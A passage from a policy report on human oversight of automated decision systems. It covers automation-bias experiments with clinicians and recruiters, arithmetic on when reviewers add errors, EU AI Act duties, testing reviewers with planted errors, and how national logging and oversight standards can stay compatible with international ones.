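In real hiring, a manager may know more about the applicants and have to defend the choice to colleagues. But HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with a similar result. People picked three of five candidates with help from simulated AI, and their choices reflected its bias. In follow-up interviews, the European professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An employer could provide both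 the guidance and feedback on decisions.

### People, AI, or both together

The result of a single experiment may depend heavily on its screen design or task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore pooled more than 100 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone.

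How well people and AI did together depended on which was stronger alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. There was some reason to hope that the overall loss would fade, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it did not appear in the 2022 and 2023 studies taken alone.

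The shortfall has not faded so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.18 to 0.52.

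The second figure is less certain than the first because only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Results varied greatly between experiments, many of which had little to do with supervising finished decisions.

The relevant figure depends on what would happen without the overseer. If caseworkers would otherwise decide every claim unaided, the office should compare people and software together with people alone, and the combination will probably look good. Laws that require human oversight are usually written for cases where the software would otherwise decide by itself. The office should then compare the combination with the software alone, and the overseer may make the results worse.

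Combinations of people and AI did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests that a caseworker might contribute more by phoning claimants about missing documents than by repeating the software's calculation.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine has some of the most useful recent experiments, because researchers can write a case with an agreed diagnosis and then plant a mistake in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations.

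The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

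The scores average all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice the average. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may have helped a little, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer version of ChatGPT. Every physician faced errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light that came from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

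This is encouraging, but the warning came from other AI models. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could stay green, and the doctor would have even less reason to doubt the advice.

Showing the AI's sources can also lead overseers into errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their answers. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

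In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the citations. Still, a supplier that adds citations to help overseers interpret the output, which Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do, might make some errors harder to catch.

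Two pathology studies show how much the setting matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made 560 assessments with AI support and changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Results were much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations. Just 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. However, that AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so its users had few errors to adopt.

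*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some evidence from real consultations. It compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. It found no detectable difference, and presents this as strong evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot. But similar notes do not show that the doctors would have noticed a serious mistake.

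*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors with AI were not clearly better at diagnosis than the AI alone. The AI did improve the doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs.

### When a better system makes the same overseer harmful

Simple arithmetic explains how an overseer can catch many errors and still do harm. Call the AI's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that the overseer corrects *d*, and the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns *f*. After review, the error rate is:

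*e* − *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Oversight lowers the total only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. The table shows results for one reviewer, who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 3% of correct outputs, over 1,000 cases with two systems.

| | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 80 | 20 |
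| New errors the reviewer adds | 24 | 28.5 |
| Errors after review | 144 (14.4%) | 58.5 (5.85%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the better system leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to change wrongly. At an AI error rate of about 7%, this reviewer introduces as many errors as they fix.

The same calculation works for the dermatology study. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (34%), and with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right (10%):

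12.5% − 4.2% + 9.1% = 17.4%

Working alone, the physicians were wrong 29.2% of the time. They did much better with the AI, but would have done better still by always accepting its answer. They were answering exam-style questions rather than supervising a system, and in most of the 67 cases a physician stuck with a wrong first answer.

All 31 successful corrections came from physicians who had already chosen the right answer by themselves. In 44 other decisions, both the physician and the AI started out wrong, and none of those ended up right. This suggests that overseers mainly catch errors when they could have decided correctly without the AI.

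That limit is worrying when an AI can solve cases that its overseers cannot. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a diagnostic system that was right in 83% of 304 very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with textbooks and internet search. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that this was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the objection that hospitals would normally give such hard cases to specialists.

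The study compared physicians with the AI but did not measure how well they checked its diagnoses. It therefore gives a value for *e*, 17% on the very hard cases, but none for *d* or *f*. Suppose a generalist could correct 36% of the AI's errors, which is probably generous because those are likely to be the hardest cases. The generalist would cancel the benefit by overturning more than 7.4% of the AI's correct diagnoses.

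However, the formula does not settle whether to have an overseer, partly because *d* and *f* may change as the AI improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Reviewers who trust a good system may correct fewer errors but also overturn fewer correct outputs.

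The formula also counts every error equally. In the 5% column, the reviewer prevents 20 errors and adds 28.5. The review still reduces harm if each prevented error would have done at least one and a half times as much harm as each new one. A ministry might reasonably accept a few extra mistaken payments to save some claimants from losing their homes.

Appeals change the result too, because people are more likely to appeal when something has gone wrong. If 40% of appealed decisions are wrong, the same reviewer cuts that error rate to 25.8%, and may do even better if the claimant brings new evidence. Appeals therefore support the case for oversight better than approval of every decision does. But Green is right that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, so an office would also have to look for likely errors itself.

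### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

The AI Act sets no minimum *d* or maximum *f* and requires providers only to enable awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn that providers may treat this as a duty to display a notice, which they argue is not enough because the Act requires effective oversight.

A regulator would still struggle to prove a violation. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval is weak evidence of it. The caseworker might have trusted the software too much, misread a payslip or honestly agreed with the software. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and recreating them in an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check the system's records for suspiciously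 fast approvals.

The regulator also has to know what the right decision was before it can say that an overseer relied on the machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised minimum. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use a different test, so they could disagree about which decision was right.

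The Act also splits responsibility awkwardly, because its explicit duty on automation bias falls on the provider, while the deployer controls the workload and much of the training. Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers should include ensuring that they are aware of the bias, though this is not in the Act's text.

A provider could also overcorrect by designing a screen that encourages doubt about every output. With the 5% system in the table, raising *f* from 3% to 5% would add 19 errors per 1,000 cases, and *d* would have to rise from 40% to 78% to offset them.

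Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on how people work with AI. The requirement would then change with the evidence, which is sensible while the field is unsettled. But an inspector would find the requirement hard to apply, because a supplier could cite the traffic-light trial to support its design and a critic could cite the citation study against it. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention testing each oversight arrangement empirically, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

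### Planting known errors

Such a test need not be very expensive. The rewritten benefits clause includes a check every six months that uses planted errors, much like the medical trials. The European draft's clause on testing for automation bias could include the same kind of check.

If reviewers correct 45 of 50 planted errors, they score 90%, but with a sample this small, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 79%. Reviewers whose true correction rate is only 80% would get 45 or more right by luck in about one of every 20 such tests. With the same 90% score, the lower end rises to about 83% for 100 planted errors and 87% for 500.

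A standard must therefore specify whether the pass mark applies to the score or to the lower bound. If it required a lower bound of 90% on a test with 100 errors, reviewers would have to correct 96 of them. A supplier would prefer the pass mark to apply to the score, while a claimants' group would prefer it to apply to the lower bound.

The test must also include cases where the software is right, because otherwise a caseworker who overturned every recommendation would score 100%. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers correct only 79% of its errors, the pessimistic end of the result above. Review then reduces total error only if they overturn fewer than 4.2% of correct outputs. If they overturned 2 of 200 correct test cases, the upper end of the confidence interval for that rate would be about 3.6%, which is below the 4.2% threshold, so the office could be fairly confident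 that its reviewers were helping.

Those 250 cases would take less than 17 hours of reviewer time at 4 minutes each. Preparing them would take longer, because someone has to invent believable files and establish the right answer to each. The office should also measure the software's error rate, *e*, on a random sample of real cases, because the invented cases only measure *d* and *f*.

An office-wide result can hide a bad reviewer. If 23 people share 50 planted errors, each sees about two, so one person who always clicks "confirm" would barely affect the score. Testing every reviewer separately would take far more cases. It would take less work to look for unusually fast reviewers and give them extra test cases.

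The standard should also say what happens after a failure. If reviewers miss too many errors, the office might give them more time or have them record their own decision before they see the software's. Green cites evidence that recording a decision first can help, though it slows each review. If reviewers overturn too many correct outputs, the office could limit review to appeals and the cases most likely to be wrong. Green would want the first test before the agency adopts the system, initially with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the work.

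### What planted errors miss

Reviewers may behave differently when errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. But 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures may not apply in practice. An office can reduce this problem by planting few errors among many real cases, since two a day among 2,000 would hardly change what reviewers expect.

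The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. A committee member can invent a misread payslip, but may not think of a new kind of work contract that confuses the software. Real errors discovered on appeal would make better test cases, although they leave out errors that nobody appealed.

Discrimination is even harder to detect, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. In the European hiring experiment, the bias against women was visible only across many choices. To test for it, an office could create pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender and give each file in a pair to a different reviewer. It would need many pairs, and reviewers might notice the test if the files looked too similar.

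Some cases have no agreed answer. A panel of experts could settle most of them, but the test would have to leave out the rest, and those may be the cases where human judgement is most valuable, such as deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

A system can also pass a test of its overseers when nobody should be using it. Green gives the example of facial recognition, which critics oppose because it expands surveillance. If reviewers corrected every false match, the police would have a more accurate surveillance system that was harder for opponents to stop. A legislature has to decide whether to allow the use before anyone tests the overseers.

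Accountability needs a separate check. An inspector could submit a test appeal with a new payslip attached, then see whether anyone reads it, can explain the refusal and has the authority to change it.

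## Keeping national requirements compatible with international standards

A supplier can test an override button once, and the result holds wherever it sells the same software. But if the test plants errors for reviewers to catch, each office has to repeat it with its own reviewers and files. Local requirements for human oversight therefore differ in how much they reduce compatibility with international standards, and careful drafting can limit the reduction.

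### Terms, records and test results

Two countries' requirements can be compatible in their terms, in the records and connections their software uses, or in the test results their authorities accept.

Standards and laws sometimes define the same term differently, which causes avoidable trouble. ISO/IEC 24970 is a forthcoming international standard on logging, the recording of what an AI system does. The draft in the catalogue of iTeh Standards defines an AI provider as an organisation that "provides products or services that uses one or more AI systems". The benefits office fits that description because it uses AI to provide a service to claimants. Under EU law, however, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer. An official who knows only one of these definitions could easily assign the supplier's duties to the office. The main difficulty is noticing that the definitions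 differ, since one line in the contract would then prevent the mistake.

Comparing systems or moving data between them depends on what each system records. Suppose one country's benefits software logs a proposed refusal at 14:02:10 and the caseworker's confirmation at 14:02:14. An auditor can see that the review took four seconds. If another country's software logs only the date, the auditor can't tell whether a review was rushed. Nobody can add the missing times later, so countries need to agree on such details before the systems go into use.

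Suppliers could save a lot of work if countries accepted foreign test results, but this is the hardest kind of compatibility to arrange. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, says there are "no widely agreed ways of measuring quality for AI solutions". Existing metrics usually describe the underlying model instead of the whole system.

Human oversight adds another difficulty because test results also depend on the reviewers. Reviewers in one country might correct 90 of 100 planted errors, while reviewers elsewhere with less training and half the time might do much worse. A sensible agreement would accept foreign test results for the software's functions, such as whether an override reaches the payment system, and have each office test its own reviewers.

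### Logging: an international text with a European layer

Logging is the clearest case so far of an international AI standard and a regional one that fit together. Under the Vienna Agreement, in force since 1991, ISO and CEN avoid developing separate texts on the same subject. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO leads when the technical community already agrees about a problem, and CEN works alongside it or builds on the result.

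SC 42 drafted ISO/IEC 24970, and ISO and CEN began voting on the same draft on 18 November 2025. DIN plans to publish the German edition as DIN EN ISO/IEC 24970.

The draft sorts the events that trigger a log entry by where they come from:

- normal operation, such as a software error or a user's request;
- automated monitoring, such as a check that finds bias or a decline in the model's accuracy;
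- human oversight, such as a manual intervention.

The international text lists a user's override as an example of an event type and "user redress" as a possible purpose of logging. An inspector who wants to know how often caseworkers overrule the benefits software would therefore need a kind of record that the text already mentions.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went to DIN and the other members of CEN for enquiry on 28 May 2026. It lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of that standard's content counts as part of the European requirements. JTC 21 then added what EU law requires. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the purposes that Article 12 of the Act sets for logs: detecting risks, monitoring a product after sale, and helping deployers watch it in use.

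Some of the European additions define terms. "Provider" and "deployer" take their meanings from the Act, and "harm" includes interference with fundamental rights. Other additions require extra records. A system that identifies people remotely by their faces must record when it was running, which database it searched, what input it used and who reviewed the match.

The draft also requires the provider to consider whether any harm it has identified is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. That could take much longer when a family loses its home after a wrong refusal than when a payment is late.

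A supplier in Korea could design its logs to follow the international text and add the European records when it wants to sell in Europe. Most of the European additions require more information without contradicting the international text, so one product can probably satisfy both.

However, the shared core leaves much unspecified. In the draft, a logging component "does not assume a fixed structure", and the data model in an annex is only an example. Two suppliers could both conform and still record the same override in different formats, so that neither could read the other's files without a converter. A regulator who wants to compare logs from many offices would have to specify a format. The example model is the obvious choice, since other countries are more likely to pick it than a format invented by one ministry.

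Neither standard was final when last reported. On 5 June 2026, Smith reported that the international text was at the final draft stage and the European one was at enquiry. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still shows a final draft. A normal 12-week enquiry on the European text would have ended around 20 August.

The catalogue lists forecast publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. These dates can't be quite right, because prEN 18229-1 relies on ISO/IEC 24970. If both came out around then, the Commission would have less than six months to assess and cite prEN 18229-1 before the Annex III rules apply on 2 December 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 less than three months after its publication.

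Logging was also fairly easy to agree on. Engineers in most countries want to know when a system failed and who intervened, regardless of their benefits laws. They agree much less about how long a reviewer should spend on a case, so an oversight standard will probably need more national requirements added to the international ones.

### National annexes

The simplest way to add national material is to put it in a separate part and leave the international text unchanged. India did this with the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), which is identical to ISO/IEC 5338 except for a national foreword, so a supplier that already follows the ISO/IEC text doesn't need to build anything new.

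A country can add a foreword or an advisory annex to an international standard and its adoption still counts as identical, but an annex with new requirements makes the adoption modified. A country that wants to add requirements can keep the adoption identical by publishing them in a separate national standard that refers to the international text, much as Europe has done for logging. Suppliers can then see exactly which requirements are national.

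The committee could also ask SC 42 to let each country set some of the numbers in a standard. The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for designing buildings, already do this. Engineers everywhere use the same method to check whether a roof is strong enough, but each country's annex supplies the local snow load. Similarly, an oversight standard could contain one formula for the number of reviewers an office needs and let each country fill in the minimum review time. One country might choose 4 minutes and another 6, and the supplier would change a setting.

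Whichever form the committee chooses, it should check whether one product could satisfy both texts after each addition. Suppose the international standard requires a record of who made each override. A national rule could also require the time to the nearest second, because a system that met this rule would still meet the international standard. But if a national rule banned any record of the reviewer, the supplier would need two versions. A country worried about staff privacy could instead require a code in place of the name, with the employer holding the key. The logging draft leaves room for this, since it directs organisations to include the privacy rules that apply to them.

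### Performance requirements

National requirements are usually harder to reconcile with foreign rules when they prescribe a design rather than a result. Suppose one country requires a red stop button in the top right corner of the screen, and another requires it at the bottom left. A supplier selling in both countries would need two versions of the screen. If both countries required that a trained user be able to stop the software within 5 seconds from any screen, one design could pass in both. Under the WTO agreement, countries should also base their requirements on performance where appropriate.

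A national requirement has to be specific enough to test. The logging draft requires timestamps with accuracy "as appropriate for the type of the event". That wording suits an international text covering everything from chatbots to gas valves, but an inspector couldn't use it to fail anyone. A national committee can set the required accuracy for each use. Accuracy to one second is enough to show that a benefits caseworker approves refusals in four seconds, but an investigator working out why a valve opened might need hundredths of a second.

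Performance requirements work badly where two systems have to exchange data. A requirement that "logs shall be readable" does not help an inspector's software open a file in an unknown format. The committee has to prescribe the format itself, down to the field names, and it should use an existing format if there is one.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. Another matches NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has documented its oversight procedures for one framework can use a crosswalk to find where the same documents might count toward the other.

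Crosswalks vary a lot in who made them and how carefully. Saxton (2026), in *EU AI Act*, matches 31 items from the Act to the AI Adoption Controls Framework. By his count, the framework's controls meet 17 items directly and 13 partly, and he deliberately left one out of scope. Saxton discloses that he drafted the table with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day. He also rates his confidence in each match. More crosswalks should include this information, but a company using the table would still be relying on one person's reading of the law.

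Partial matches between clauses deserve the most attention. For example, an international clause might require a record of every override, while a national clause also requires the reviewer's reason. A table that marks the two as "related" is nearly useless to a supplier, who needs to know that the international clause doesn't require the reason. A system built for the national clause meets the international one, but not the reverse. It is also unsafe to infer one partial match from two others, because if framework A partly covers B, and B partly covers C, A may cover none of the part of C that B covers.

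Matching terms by their wording can also cause errors. A table that paired "AI provider" in the logging draft with "provider" in the AI Act would look correct but could treat the benefits office as the supplier.

Most crosswalks have no legal effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, providers may use independent books, guides or websites to interpret the Act, but these bring no presumption of conformity. A planned CEN-CENELEC report, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, will explain how the European standards relate to each other and to the Act, but it won't bring the presumption either. The exception is the annex at the back of a harmonised standard (Annex ZA in the logging draft), which matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, the annex shows which requirements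 the presumption covers.

### Recognising each other's certifiers

Mutual recognition lets a regulator accept checks by certifiers in another country. For example, an accreditor in Australia assesses a certifier against ISO/IEC 42006. Accreditors from other countries assess the Australian accreditor, which in turn helps assess them. If they all pass, a buyer in Germany has reason to trust a certificate from a certifier it has never heard of. The ICC considers mutual recognition one of the keys to a coherent system of AI standards.

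A country can trust a foreign certifier without accepting foreign requirements. In many trade agreements, a certifier in the exporting country checks products against the importing country's rules. This saves the exporter the cost of foreign inspectors and perhaps months of waiting, but its software still has to meet every local requirement. Before accepting products that meet the exporting country's requirements instead, the importing country has to decide that those requirements protect people equally well. Agreeing on this is much harder for requirements meant to prevent wrongly refused benefits than for limits on battery temperature.

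Recognition would also do little for some of the systems in this report's examples. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of benefits software check their own conformity, so there is no outside certifier to recognise. Where the Act requires an outside check, as it does for some biometric systems, it allows foreign assessors to carry it out under an agreement with the EU.

### A worked example: three local additions

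Suppose a country adopts ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, once the standard is published. The country keeps the text unchanged and writes an annex with three requirements for benefits offices. Because these requirements use "shall" and the international text is guidance, the country publishes the annex as a separate national standard.

A foreign supplier sells the software, and the office has 2,000 proposed refusals a day. The annex requires alerts in both languages, limits each reviewer to 90 cases a day (4 minutes per case over 360 usable minutes), and lets refused claimants take their cases to a local tribunal.

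| Addition | What the supplier can configure | When it needs a redesign | What falls on the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in both languages | Load the translations and let each user choose | The text is part of the code, or the software writes explanations that are unreliable in one language | Make sure each reviewer uses a language they understand |
| At most 90 cases per reviewer a day | Set the limit in the queue | The software sends out refusals that nobody has reviewed by a deadline | Employ enough reviewers |
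| Appeal to a local tribunal | Add the tribunal and deadline to the letter, and keep logs for longer | The software can't reopen a closed case or show the data it used at the time | Answer appeals and carry out the tribunal's orders |

Adding languages is cheap if the software was built for export. A supplier with 400 messages of 15 words each has 6,000 words to translate, so at 0.15 euros a word, two languages cost 1,800 euros. Testing whether reviewers react correctly to the translated alerts might cost more, but only that test shows whether the requirement has worked.

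The case limit costs the supplier almost nothing, but the office still needs the 23 reviewers from the earlier calculation, at a total of 920,000 euros a year. The fixed limit is also rather crude, because reviewers have to stop early if their 90 cases are simple and rush if they are difficult. A limit based on measured review time would be fairer, and the supplier could still build it in as a setting.

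The appeal route affects how long the software needs to keep its logs, as well as what the letter says. Suppose claimants have 12 months to appeal. A supplier that designed its product for the EU might delete logs after six months, the minimum in the AI Act, and the tribunal would then have no record of why the software proposed the refusal. Keeping the logs for longer is technically easy. If the office handles 500,000 cases a year and each record takes 20 kilobytes, a year of logs takes 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The greater drawback is the loss of privacy, since the office holds sensitive data on claimants for twice as long.

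The tribunal must also be able to get the logs. According to VDE's summary, the international draft allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The annex should therefore expressly give the tribunal permission, or the office may refuse access in good faith.

The ability to reopen an old case is the addition most likely to need new engineering. Suppose it costs the supplier 60,000 euros to build. If six countries want this function and describe it by its result, the supplier can build it once, at 10,000 euros per country. If each country prescribes its own screens and steps, the supplier might have to build it six times, for 360,000 euros. Better drafting could avoid most of the extra 300,000 euros caused by incompatible requirements.

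No change in drafting will remove the 920,000 euros for reviewers, because the office would pay that even if every country had the same limit. The money pays for the oversight itself, and counting it as a cost of divergent standards makes local requirements look far worse for trade than they are.

### Estimates of what divergence costs

The amounts in the example are invented, and real ones need careful reading. The ICC, an interested party, argues that national and regional requirements raise costs and slow the adoption of AI, but it gives no figure.

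Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, about how they were dealing with the upcoming standards. Interviews like these are good at showing where small companies have difficulty. But a sample of 23 organisations, described as leading ones, can't show what an average supplier pays. The interviews also covered one set of European rules, not the differences between two countries' rules.

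Before the AI Act was final, the European Commission commissioned an estimate of compliance costs. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, put the yearly cost at 29,277 euros for an AI system worth about 170,000 euros. Human oversight accounted for 7,764 euros of that, and documents and record-keeping for 4,390. The figures are modelled from assumptions about working time and apply to a company that starts with none of the required practices in place.

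That estimate also covers only one law. As a rough guide, a supplier that had to repeat all its work on oversight and records for a second country would pay about 12,000 euros more a year for each system. If the second country accepted the same logs and the same tests of the software's functions, the supplier would pay only for the differences. For a company considering ten markets for one product, the saving could determine whether it enters the smaller ones.

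A national standards body could collect better figures during its public enquiry by asking each supplier that objects to a local clause how many engineering hours the clause would add, counted separately from translation, staffing and work that the international standard already requires. Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate, but a competitor or a claimants' group can challenge a specific estimate, such as 400 hours for a log setting, much more easily than a general warning about fragmentation.
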